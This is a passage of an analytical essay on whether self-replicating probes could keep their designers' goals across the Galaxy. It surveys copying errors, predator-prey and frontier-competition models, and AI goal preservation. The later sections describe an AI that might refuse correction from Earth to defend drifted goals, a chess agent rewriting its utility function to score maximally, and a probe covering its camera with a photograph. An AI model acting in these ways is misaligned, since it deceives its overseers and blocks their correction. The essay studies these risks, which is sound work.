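Each copying can introduce an error into a probe's goals. A particular probe's risk of having altered goals depends on the number of copyings between it and the first probe, because only errors in its own line of descent can reach it. For the same number of copyings, a probe in a fleet of 100 billion, roughly one for each star in the Galaxy, is at no greater risk than a probe in a fleet of a thousand. If each copying alters the goals with probability u, a probe g copyings from the first still has the original goals with probability (1 − u)ᵍ.

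The number of copying generations, g, depends on how the probes spread. If the number of probes doubles with each generation, it passes 100 billion after 37 generations, since 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. The slow wave of 10-light-year hops needs about 10,000 generations to cross the Galaxy, while launching every probe from one origin takes only one or two.

| Route to 100 billion stars | Generations | Last probes with original goals, if 1 copying in 1,000 goes wrong | If 1 copying in a million goes wrong |
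|---|---|---|---|
| All launched from one origin | 1 to 2 | at least 99.8% | at least 99.9998% |
| Doubling each round | 37 | 96% | 99.996% |
| Hops of 10 light-years | 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% |

In each case the probes make about 100 billion copies, but the outcomes in the middle column range from almost complete fidelity to almost none. The doubling figure assumes that later probes fly past stars that earlier ones have settled. A fleet that always moves to the next star needs 10,000 generations no matter how fast it multiplies.

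Finnveden's scheme would meet even the strictest of these requirements. At 510 years per hop, the pace of the slow wave in the earlier light-lag example, 10,000 hops take about 5 million years. With a failure rate of one in 10,000 per billion years, the chance that storage errors corrupt a given line of descent in that time is about one in two million. Copying would need equally good protection, but this is easier to achieve because the parent can compare the finished copy with the original before launch and start again if they differ.

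Errors also matter more the earlier they occur. In a doubling fleet, a fault in the first copying passes to half of all the probes, while a fault in the last round affects only one. Designers should therefore concentrate their checking on the earliest copies, which they can also still inspect in person.

Fleet size does matter when a single altered probe can do disproportionate damage. If one copy in a million has a new error, a fleet of 100 billion would contain about 100,000 of them. Most would be harmless or fatal to the probe, but an error that made a probe reproduce faster or prey on other probes could do harm well beyond that probe's own descendants.

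### Kowald's error catastrophe

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that a line of probes could fail even if every stored bit stayed correct, because the machines themselves would get worse.

The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. They make occasional mistakes, and a faulty ribosome makes more of them. In mathematical models from the 1970s, the outcome depends on how accurate the ribosomes are. Below a critical threshold of accuracy, each generation is worse than the one before until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a steady level and the line can continue indefinitely.

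A probe's factory faces the same danger, since its machine tools make the next factory's machine tools. Cutting, weighing and welding are never perfectly accurate, and a slightly inaccurate lathe makes a slightly worse lathe. Kowald illustrates this with a deliberately simple model, in which the functional state of generation n is

S(n) = qⁿ,

where q is the share of function that survives each copying. A worse factory also takes longer to make a copy:

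T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d).

Here S_d is the level at which copying stops, and k scales the copying time. Kowald assumes a loss of 5 per cent per generation (q = 0.95), a breakdown level of 10 per cent and 500 years for the first copy, which makes k equal to 425. With these values, the 20th copy takes about 1,600 years, the 40th takes nearly 15,000, and copying stops after about 45 generations. If the stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes fly at 1 per cent of light speed, they cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years but take another 114,000 to cover the next 100. They never get beyond 225 light-years, a distance they would have reached in 45,000 years without the decline.

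The result depends on q. At a loss of 1 per cent per copy, the line of probes would last about 229 generations. For it to last the 10,000 generations of a slow wave across the Galaxy, the loss would have to stay below about 0.023 per cent. The model also makes breakdown inevitable for any q below 1, so it leaves out the steady state that real cells reach. Kowald admits this and agrees that engineers could in principle build a probe above the threshold.

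Kowald argues that nobody would want to copy probes that accurately. Greater accuracy takes time, because it means rejecting more parts, doing more inspection and copying more machinery, and designers with finite lives prefer quick results. He guesses, generously, that intelligent beings live a few millennia at most, whereas even a flawless probe fleet would take 40,000 years to reach stars 200 light-years away. The best design for them is therefore a probe that copies itself quickly, covers nearby stars and eventually fails. Each civilisation in the Galaxy would then have probes only in a small sphere around it, which would explain why NASA's Dawn spacecraft found none on Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt.

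This answers the Fermi paradox only if every civilisation makes the same choice, since a single exception could fill the Galaxy. It also assumes that biological beings with short time horizons make that choice. A government or church that wanted its values to last for ever would have a strong reason to pay for the extra accuracy, and so would an AI that expected to exist for millions of years. Kowald has shown at most that probes might stop early if their designers don't care about the distant future, and such designers are the least likely to attempt lock-in.

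### Ellery's safeguards

In a 2025 paper on technosignatures, Ellery replies directly to Kowald, arguing that layers of error detection and correction, together with a limit on the number of generations, would preserve the probes' "genetic integrity" and so eliminate any cumulative catastrophe. This does not answer Kowald, whose probes decline even with perfect blueprints. A generation limit would only stop the probes from replicating after a set number of generations.

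The same paper also remarks, more relevantly, that precision measurement and calibration could maintain the quality of manufacture. In the decline Kowald describes, each machine inherits the faults of the one that made it, like a photocopy of a photocopy. If the factory instead measures every part against the dimensions in the stored blueprint, each generation starts from the same standard. The measuring instruments must also be accurate, but they can be calibrated against constants of nature, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, which is the same at every star. Error correction then helps the hardware indirectly, by keeping the blueprint intact. Kowald would reply that all this measuring takes time. Nobody has yet run such a factory for even one generation.

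Ellery and Eiben propose storing five copies of the machine's instructions, as the Space Shuttle had five computers, with several layers of error-correcting code on top. They say that space systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion and that one in 10¹⁵ would be desirable. Their design is for a much simpler machine than an AI that takes up a petabyte. Even at the better rate, each copy of a petabyte file would contain about eight errors, so an AI of that size would need a further layer of error correction. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) suggests storing the instructions in magnetic cores threaded with wire, a type of memory that resists radiation and that a lunar factory could make. At the density given in that paper, a petabyte would fill more than 3 cubic kilometres.

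The built-in limit imitates the one on cell division. A human cell can divide only about 50 times, because each division shortens the telomeres, the protective ends of its chromosomes. Ellery would give each machine a tail of blank memory cells. To begin each copy, the machine physically removes one memory cell from its tail, then builds the offspring with a tail of the same reduced length. Once the tail is gone, neither machine can copy itself again. Ellery chose physical removal because a missing part is harder to restore by accident than a number in a register. If each machine makes two offspring per round, 24 rounds yield 424 billion machines, which Ellery considers enough for the Galaxy.

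A limit of 24 generations allows enough machines but may not let them spread far enough. With hops of 10 light-years, they would get only 240 light-years from home, little farther than Kowald's failing probes. For the slow wave to cross the Galaxy, the limit would have to be about 10,000 generations, which would do little to restrain a runaway in the meantime.

Ellery acknowledges the counter's weakness. Producing two offspring per round requires a second counter, and if this one fails, the machine may go on copying without limit, as a cancer cell does. As a last defence, the machine stores a computer virus. If it starts on a third offspring in one round, the virus rewrites its neural networks so that they can do little except reproduce their own settings. Even if the counters and the virus failed together only once in a trillion copyings, the chance of at least one runaway in a fleet of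 424 billion machines would be about a third. A runaway machine also keeps multiplying after all the others have stopped. Ellery and Eiben conclude that error correction would slow evolution but not halt it.

### Goals and hardware

Kowald's argument and Marinko's doubts about mining and metallurgy concern how far probes can spread, not whether their goals change. Kowald assumes the goals stay fixed, writing that probes "will never change their minds or question their mission". If an error catastrophe stops the factories after 45 generations, the designers' values still hold within the region the probes have reached for as long as the machines there last, but the stars beyond it stay open to anyone with better probes.

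Bad hardware could still corrupt goals. Worn factories might make memory chips whose bits flip more often, and because one factory makes all of a probe's chips, its copies of the goals would deteriorate together. The type of computer also matters, because error correction requires discrete values such as 0 and 1, so that a slightly weak signal for 1 still counts as exactly 1. Ellery and Eiben would run their machine on analogue neural circuits, in which a component that is slightly off changes the output slightly. They acknowledge that such circuits need individual tuning to compensate for variations in manufacture. The stored goals could then be perfect while the machine's behaviour shifted with every generation of parts. This would be Kowald's decline in the one place where it would affect values. Designers who want their goals to last therefore have good reason to choose digital computers.

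In von Neumann's scheme, a damaged goal does not stop a machine from copying itself. Ellery and Eiben also suggest that engineers might design replicators in which every mutation is disabling, which would close this gap. One way would be to encrypt the factory's blueprints with a key computed from the goal file. A probe with even one wrong bit in its goals could then no longer read the instructions for building offspring, so it could not pass the altered goals on. A fault that bypassed the encryption and left the blueprints readable could still be passed on, but it would have to be far more specific than a random bit flip.

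Their remaining safeguard is to fix the weights of the machine's neural networks before launch and forbid any learning afterwards, so that its behaviour stays known. This may be acceptable for a digging machine on the Moon, but the AI at the icy moon has to learn about the structures before it can judge them. Error correction does not protect against value drift through learning.

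## Population and economic models: do mutants or fast expanders win?

Redundant storage can make altered goals very rare, but a fleet of 100 billion probes might still contain some mutants. How much these mutants matter depends on how fast their descendants multiply and what they do to other probes. Biologists and economists have equations for both. Astronomers mostly apply these equations to the Fermi paradox, to estimate how many probes there should be. Lock-in depends on whose goals the probes carry, and on that question the same equations can support the opposite conclusion.

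### The dispute over mutants

Tipler argued in 1980 that a single civilisation with self-replicating probes could fill the Galaxy within 300 million years. Since we see no probes here, he concluded that no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such machines. According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, they reasoned that a mutant probe might wipe out its makers' home world or escape every limit on its reproduction. If it escaped those limits, its descendants would turn all the matter in the Galaxy into probes.

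In his original paper, Tipler had already conceded the danger of mutation. He answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and design probes so that no faulty copy ever starts working. Wiley thinks a checksum might be enough for this. A checksum is a number computed from the whole program, and it almost always changes if any part of the program does.

The physicist Gregory Benford took a middle position in one of the replies to Tipler that *Physics Today* printed in March 1982 under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. He expected cosmic rays to alter the machines steadily. He thought a wise society might still launch them but would keep them within a few hundred parsecs, or roughly a thousand light-years, of home.

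Sagan and Newman give designers a reason to hesitate, but this restraint works only if everyone exercises it, and their argument gives no reason to expect that. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) notes that one civilisation's decision to launch would be enough to put a probe at every star. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, adds that the members of a civilisation rarely all agree, and that with advanced enough technology a handful of them could launch a fleet.

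Wiley also argues that the risk is small. Settling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion copyings, while a human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. Wiley infers that even without careful engineering, the risk for a whole fleet would be only about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject the comparison because a probe would have many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex software. But they agree that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation.

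If a mutant does nothing worse than breed faster, the danger depends mainly on how early it appears, not on the total number of copyings. Suppose that normal probes make one copy per round, so the fleet doubles, and that a mutant makes two, so its line triples. A mutant that appears in round 13, when the fleet has about 8,000 probes, ends up with roughly half of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars. One that appears in round 20, among a million probes, gets fewer than one star in a thousand before the free stars run out. If one copying in a million produces such a mutant, the chance of getting one among the first 8,000 copies is below 1 per cent. Careful checks on the earliest copies would remove most of that remaining danger.

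A mutant that attacks other probes is more dangerous, because it does not need free stars.

### Probes that eat probes

In another letter in the same issue of *Physics Today*, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that some machines would eventually cannibalise the rest. Ore is hard to mine and refine, whereas another probe is already finished material. The only open question they saw was how long the probes would be able to recognise their own kind. They argued that infallible copying would take infinite energy. That may be so, but error correction gets very close to infallible with modest resources.

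Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand turned the idea into an explanation of the Fermi paradox in 2005: predators keep the number of probes so low that we never notice any. Forgan tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. The model has 500 stars in the part of the Galaxy thought most suitable for life, joined by the shortest network of routes that connects them all. At each star, the numbers of prey R and predators P change as follows:

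dR/dt = b_R R (1 − R/K) − d_R R P − outflow + inflow

dP/dt = b_P P R − d_P P − outflow + inflow

R and P are in thousands of probes, and time is in millions of years. Prey multiply at the rate b_R until they approach K, the number the star can support, and die when they meet predators. Predators multiply only by eating prey and die off at the rate d_P. Forgan's standard values are b_R = 0.6, d_R = 1.333, b_P = 1, d_P = 1 and K = 20.

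Both populations rise and fall at first, with a period of about 9 million years, and then settle. Setting the growth rates to zero gives the equilibrium, which is R = d_P/b_P = 1 for prey and P ≈ 0.43 for predators. A star that could support 20,000 prey therefore ends up with about 1,000 prey and 430 predators.

When Forgan makes probes travel between stars a million times less often, the network takes 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the totals are about the same. When breeding rates or resources differ from star to star, the totals keep oscillating. Large numbers of prey survive in every run. Forgan concludes that predators do not explain the Fermi paradox, since a thousand probes per star are still far too many.

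The same result would be less reassuring to designers who want their goals to last, because their probes survive everywhere but at only 5 per cent of the number each star could support. A higher birth rate would not help, since the equilibrium number of prey, d_P/b_P, depends on neither the prey's birth rate nor the star's capacity. Doubling the probes' birth rate would leave their number unchanged and double the number of predators.

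The foxes-and-rabbits model also has a flaw when applied to machines. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a predatory probe can still mine asteroids. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, therefore give the mutants a food supply of their own. With x for the original probes and y for the mutants, their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

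A is the rate at which mutants multiply by mining, and B is the rate at which originals turn into mutants. α is the originals' growth, β is their losses to predators, δ is the predators' gain from eating them, and γ is the predators' death rate. The main example uses α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01, in unspecified units of time.

In this model the original probes die out. Even if the mutants never catch anything, their population y grows at the rate A − γ = 0.75. Once y passes (α − B)/β, which is 1.98 here, the mutants destroy originals faster than the originals can copy themselves, and y never falls back below that level. The outcome is the same if B is zero, so a single mutation is enough. The total number of probes still grows about as fast as it would without mutants, and Chen and colleagues conclude that predators explain the Fermi paradox even less well than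 Forgan thought. But this is the worst result for the designers' goals, because the galaxy fills with probes that have none of them.

The difference between the two papers also affects whether designers should include a "kill code" that stops a probe from foraging once it no longer recognises its own kind. Chen and colleagues warn against this, because a mutation that damaged the link between recognition and foraging might produce predators that eat only original probes. Both populations would then oscillate or level off, and the fleet would stop growing exponentially. Because they want growth, they would rather keep the two systems separate and let the mutants take over. Designers who care about their goals should prefer predators that starve without prey, because then some of the original probes survive. But they would also have to consider the warning that linking the systems could make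 predators more likely to arise.

The outcome of these equations depends on β, the predators' success in catching prey. Wiley doubts that they would catch many. Probes can meet only at stars, and the originals head outwards at full speed, pausing only to copy themselves. The predators have to pause to copy themselves too. A predator that arises east of the home star cannot catch the wave moving west, at least until that wave reaches the edge of the Galaxy. It can only cast a "shadow", a region behind it that the original probes never reach. Nicholson and Forgan agree that predators with the same top speed as their prey would struggle.

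This is a good defence of probes as explorers, but probes that settle around a star cannot flee. Nicholson and Forgan note that probes which stay behind in explored regions are open to attack, and lock-in depends on those probes. If predators advanced at 2 per cent of light speed, the pace of the slow wave described earlier, they could visit every star in the Galaxy within about 5 million years. The designers' goals would then survive only where probes could defend the stars they had settled, which is a question of military strategy.

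### Hanson's frontier

Designers can lose the Galaxy even if no probe's goals ever change. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) shows how competition for empty stars could lead to this. Sagan and Newman had argued that violent civilisations destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones live long enough to colonise. Hanson wanted to replace such intuitions with economics, and found a selection effect that works in the opposite direction once colonists leave home.

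The model makes four main assumptions:

- Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first probe to land gets it.
- The colonists' values differ, or can change, and each colony acts on its own.
- Technology has stopped improving.
- The expansion has gone on long enough for selection to take effect.

A colony gathers resources R, and each probe it launches costs C. Dust and breakdowns destroy so many probes that the colony must launch A of them for one to arrive. The number of new colonies that each colony founds is therefore

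G = R / (C × A).

Suppose that colonies at the very front had G = 2. Some could launch a little sooner or send their probes a little farther, accepting fewer surviving offspring in return for a faster advance. As long as their G stayed above 1, their line would keep growing, pull ahead, and become the new front. This continues until the front is stable at G = 1, where a colony's probes found only one new colony on average and the rest of its effort has gone into speed.

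Survival in flight also becomes extremely valuable. If the danger per light-year is constant, halving it reduces the number of probes needed from A to the square root of A. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain probes are as effective as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough. But in the cases he can solve, a colony does best to wait until its local growth has begun to slow before launching.

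Hanson compares the result to a wildfire whose front consumes whatever burns quickly and leaves the thick trunks standing. Colonists who fall behind have inherited their ancestors' preferences, so they rush to catch up instead of settling down to build lasting civilisations. If designers wanted their probes to build something, the lineages that stopped to build would be left behind.

Much of this depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, which gives selection many generations to act on, whereas the long-range colonisation that Armstrong and Sandberg propose involves few.

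The assumption about stragglers matters just as much. Hanson admits that slower waves with different preferences could follow the first and use what it left. A second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would still reach about half the first wave's volume, since 0.79³ is 0.49. If the first wave leaves most starlight and most heavy material untouched, the lineage that reaches the most stars may not get the most use out of them.

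Competition is also only one possibility. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of goals among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, so rules against racing are possible.

### A race between two lineages

How large a difference in spending does it take for one set of goals to crowd out another? Suppose that two lineages start with one star each. In every round, a star that puts all its resources into launches founds one new colony, so the first lineage doubles. The second lineage spends part of its resources on whatever it values and reinvests only a share s, so it grows by a factor of 1 + s. As long as free stars remain within reach, after n rounds the second lineage has

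((1 + s)/2)ⁿ

times as many stars as the first. The race ends when the free stars run out. In the Galaxy this takes about 36 rounds. If the race could continue in the same way through all 20 billion reachable galaxies, with 100 billion stars in each, it would take about 70.

| Share the second lineage reinvests | Its share of the stars when the Galaxy is full | Its share when all reachable galaxies are full |
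|---|---|---|
| 98% | 41% | 33% |
| 90% | 13% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.003% | about one star in 700 million |

A lineage that diverts 2 per cent of its resources to its own purposes loses some ground but still holds a large part of the Galaxy. The gap would become decisive only after a few hundred rounds, and the stars would run out long before then. A single lineage that doubled 100 times would need 10³⁰ stars, hundreds of millions of times as many as we could ever reach. A lineage that diverts 10 per cent falls far behind in about 20 rounds, while stars are still available. One that consumes half its resources almost disappears.

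Doubling protects the second lineage because it uses up the free stars very quickly, but a slow wave offers no such protection. Suppose the two lineages race for the same stars along a route, and each stop takes the first lineage 500 years on average and the second 510, because the second again diverts 2 per cent. Luck varies the length of each stop, with a standard deviation of 100 years. After 37 hops, the second lineage is on average 370 years behind, but luck typically shifts the gap by about 860 years, so it still has roughly one chance in three of being ahead. After 200 hops, the average gap equals the typical effect of luck. After 10,000 hops, the average gap is 100,000 years and the typical effect of luck is only 14,000, so the second lineage has practically no chance of finding a free star at the front.

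The slow route is therefore worse for the designers' goals, because it requires many more rounds of copying and turns small differences in spending into large differences in territory.

### Copying the winning strategy

The second lineage in this example can remedy this by reinvesting everything until the free stars are gone and only then turning to what it values. It would then hold half the Galaxy, whatever its values are. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, discusses the general form of this idea, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy their rivals' strategies. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competes with a machine that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in exactly the same way and differ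 only in what they finally make.

Carrying the extra instructions would put a probe at almost no disadvantage. A petabyte stored at the density of DNA weighs about 8 micrograms, so even 25 copies of a petabyte-sized goal file would add less than a thousandth of 1 per cent to the mass of a 30-gram replicator. The probe would need slightly more launch energy but would fly no slower. Its rival would also have to carry instructions.

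A patient agent could easily tolerate the wait. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial on the Sagan–Tipler debate, cites an estimate that 24 generations could settle the Galaxy in about a million years. At that pace, 36 rounds would take 1.5 million years, while a star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. Colonies far behind the front could switch earlier, once any probe they launched would arrive too late to claim a free star.

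Selection at the frontier can only act on what colonists do there, and a probe that plans to build a civilisation later behaves there exactly like one with no later plans. This considerably weakens Hanson's conclusion. In his model, stragglers keep racing because they have a fixed desire to be near the front. A straggler whose goal was to spread only while that helped, and then to build, would stop.

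But if selection cannot act on the second half of that goal, "then build", it can't preserve it either. Other mechanisms, mainly error correction, would have to preserve it through every round of copying. The strategy also requires an AI that is still willing to stop after a million years of doing nothing but expanding.

If every lineage copies the fastest strategy, all of them may burn resources they would have preferred to keep. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, in which competition leaves every party worse off than it could have been. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilisations could agree to slow down together, since they would all gain from it.

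### Locusts

Such an agreement is impossible with agents whose value systems Carlsmith calls "locusts", because they want only to grow and consume as fast as they can. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, whereas a paperclip maximiser would rather turn it into paperclips. The locust's rivals could do the same only by destroying what they were competing for, and they could not bargain with the locust because it wants the waste they want to avoid.

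How much a locust gains depends on physics, as Carlsmith says. A probe that already travels at 99 per cent of light speed can never become much more than 1 per cent faster, but even 1 per cent would get it to a galaxy a billion light-years away about 10 million years sooner, which is enough time to take the galaxy over. A locust needs a galaxy to burn before it can gain this advantage. If almost every galaxy receives its first probe directly from the Sun, few journeys start from a galaxy that a locust already owns. The danger is greater in an expansion that advances galaxy by galaxy, because each conquest can supply the resources for the next.

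Locusts could emerge even if no designer wanted them. Carlsmith sees a gradual pressure in their direction, because agents that come to value power and growth for their own sake may have an edge over those that treat them as means. The same pressure would act on probes, because a probe that has come to value expansion for its own sake doesn't have to remember to stop, as one that treats expansion as a temporary task does.

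Carlsmith lists several other ways copying could fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. They may have to protect something fragile, such as biological humans, or the most effective strategy may involve suffering they are unwilling to cause. Agents that don't care whether their successors share their values don't have to spend resources on preventing value drift, and reckless agents save the time others spend on reflection.

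The rule about living things at the icy moon belongs on this list because a probe can't put off sparing the ocean until the race is over, as it could with building a civilisation. By then the ocean would be gone. If the rule adds ten years of searching for other metal at each stop, the probe is in the same position as the lineage that diverted 2 per cent. It would do well enough in a short race but lose almost everything at the front of a 10,000-hop one. Competition therefore threatens rules about how probes behave on the way much more than plans for what they do afterwards.

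Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that a future shaped by locusts could have value. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with any mind that can reflect on itself. Competition might also have no single winning type, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, and this could keep a locust world varied. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that unrestrained competition would be very bad, and thinks the best futures would require considerable control over it, at least where locusts are concerned. Such control would have to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or stop them before they grew too strong. Carlsmith finds that prospect frightening too, because a power able to do this everywhere could also impose tyranny or end all growth and learning.

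## Arguments about learning minds: would a faithful copy keep its goals?

If a lineage of probes expands first and builds later, its AI must still have the goal of building after a million years of expansion. Error correction can keep the file containing the plan intact for that long. But the AI also has to learn on the way, and learning can change its goals without corrupting any data.

### Learning without errors

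Over a century of measurements at the icy moon, the AI forms new concepts and revises its habits of thought, while its code runs exactly as the designers wrote it. Because this learning would change its network every day, a checksum of the network would change too and could not show whether the AI's values had changed.

How much learning threatens an AI's goals depends on where those goals are stored. If the AI keeps a scoring rule in one file and its knowledge of the world in another, it could learn for a million years without changing the rule, and storing redundant copies of that one file would provide most of the protection its values needed. If a single network holds both, the same connections affect what the AI predicts about ice and how much it cares about an unfamiliar organism, so learning about ice might change how much it cares about the organism.

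Human minds seem to be of the mixed kind, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this results from how they evolved. Organisms tell good from bad with many mechanisms, which evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. The paper concludes that value systems are mostly implicit and that no mathematical utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) could capture them. That seems too strong for goals in general. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, and a programmer could write that goal down fairly easily. But if the argument holds for human values, the goals that designers can most easily keep in a separate file are the ones they would least want to give their probes.

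Finnveden and colleagues list four things that change people's values: hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. People probably evolved to be open to such changes because the changes helped our ancestors reproduce. Designers who understood how training shapes an AI's goals could build one without hunger, ageing or the wish to fit in, but they could not keep new information from it.

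### When a concept stops fitting the world

Even a perfectly separate goal has to refer to something, and the AI may discover that this thing does not exist in the form its designers imagined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. In one example, an AI has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all, so the AI no longer knows how to apply its goal, even though the goal file is intact.

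De Blanc works through a much smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost cell. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. To carry the goal over, de Blanc's program looks for a translation between the four-cell and five-cell models that lets each predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The new value of a cell is the average of the old values of the cells it corresponds to.

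The table shows the translation the program found. The last column adds a second goal that is not in de Blanc's paper, staying in the right half of the corridor.

| Cell in the new model | Corresponds to | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is the right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | old cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | old cell 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
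| 4 | old cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | old cell 4 | 1 | 1 |

The original goal carries over, because the new corridor still has a right-hand end. The second goal carries over less well, because the middle cell counts as half satisfying it, although the designers thought of each cell as either inside the right half or outside it.

The structures at the icy moon are like the middle cell, because they resemble the living and lifeless things in the designers' model about equally. A translation of this kind would give the ocean half the protection of a living one, so the AI might dig if it valued the metal more than half as much as a living ocean. Nobody chose that policy, but it follows from a faithful copy of the rule and a reasonable method of applying it.

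De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The program searches from random starting points and found several different translations. De Blanc reports the best from ten runs. Two probes in a fleet could therefore end up with different meanings of "alive" even if their files were identical. Designers could remove this source of difference by fixing the starting points in advance, but they could not ensure that both probes received the same evidence.

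Designers could also define the goal in terms of the AI's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because readings are only a proxy for the world. An AI whose goal is for its camera to show undisturbed ice could dig up the ocean and put a photograph in front of the lens.

### Would the AI protect its own goals?

An intelligent probe would know about these dangers and might guard against them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, its future self would work against what it now wants, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. Bostrom calls this aim of preserving one's goals goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals,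 because an agent should revise its intermediate goals whenever it learns a better way to reach the final ones. Bostrom thinks it may matter more to software than survival does, since a program that can duplicate itself has little reason to preserve any particular body.

This would make a probe careful about the copies it builds. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that such systems will want to scatter copies of themselves for safety, but that each will still be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of any other agent's. A probe would therefore have its own reasons to inspect its copies before launch.

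*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses at every step both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. They imagine a chess program that earns rewards between 0 and 1 and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program discounts each step by 10 per cent relative to the one before. A score of 1 at every step then adds up to 10, while the average of 0.5 it expects from playing chess adds up to 5.

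- If it scores the future with the utility function it will have by then, the change is worth 10, and it makes the change.
- If it scores the future with its present utility function, it sees that it would stop trying to win. The change is worth about 0, and it plays on.
- If it does not foresee what changing itself would do, it sees no difference and may make the change by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees its effects and judges the future by its present goals. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that such an agent has at least one best plan in which it leaves its goals unchanged. The later proof shows that it does so in all of its best plans, which designers need if nothing may go wrong.

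Bostrom and Omohundro both list exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its goals that takes a lot of storage and will probably never matter. Probes would have little reason to do this because they can store a petabyte in a few micrograms, so bargaining is a more realistic exception for them. If two lineages meet at a star, each might rewrite its goals so that it wants to keep their treaty, and let the other inspect the result. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, one of Finnveden's co-authors, with a similar case in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, in order to deter attackers. Such changes would not count as value drift, because the earlier self endorses them, but after enough treaties the probe's values might have little in common with those of its designers.

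Some philosophers reject the argument itself. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards. A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still has the goal and is giving up a necessary means to it. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, a short clarification, replies that keeping a goal is usually useful but that instrumental rationality does not require it.

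In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds more broadly that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence shows strongly enough that AIs with very different goals would all seek power. Both criticisms weaken predictions about an AI of unknown design. They matter less for a probe whose designers want lock-in, because they can try to build an agent that judges the future by its present goals, whether or not rationality requires it.

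A bigger limitation is that goal preservation protects whatever goals the AI has at the moment. An AI that has drifted without noticing will defend its new goals as firmly as its old ones, and might refuse a correction from Earth. If each century of learning changed 1 per cent of its judgements about what to protect, nearly two-thirds of them would have changed at least once after 10,000 years, even though the AI had resisted every change it noticed.

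### Trusting a successor

A probe that improves its own software, or designs a better one for its offspring, must decide whether to trust a mind it cannot fully predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 and called it "tiling", because the desired property should repeat from one agent to the next like tiles. In their setting, the parent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it tries to build a child that follows the same rule.

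The parent can easily show that the child will act only on a proof of safety. It must then infer that an action is safe because the child has proved it safe. If the child uses the same system of logic as the parent, Martin Löb's theorem blocks that inference. A consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The parent would have to check each of the child's proofs, which defeats the purpose of building a child that can think for itself.

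The parent could trust a child with a weaker system of logic, but then the grandchild's system has to be weaker still. This limits the number of generations, as Ellery's tail of removable memory cells does. A fleet that needs only 37 generations could start with a strong enough system if copying were the only step that required a weaker one. But an AI that rewrote its own software every year would go through 500 levels while it built a single offspring.

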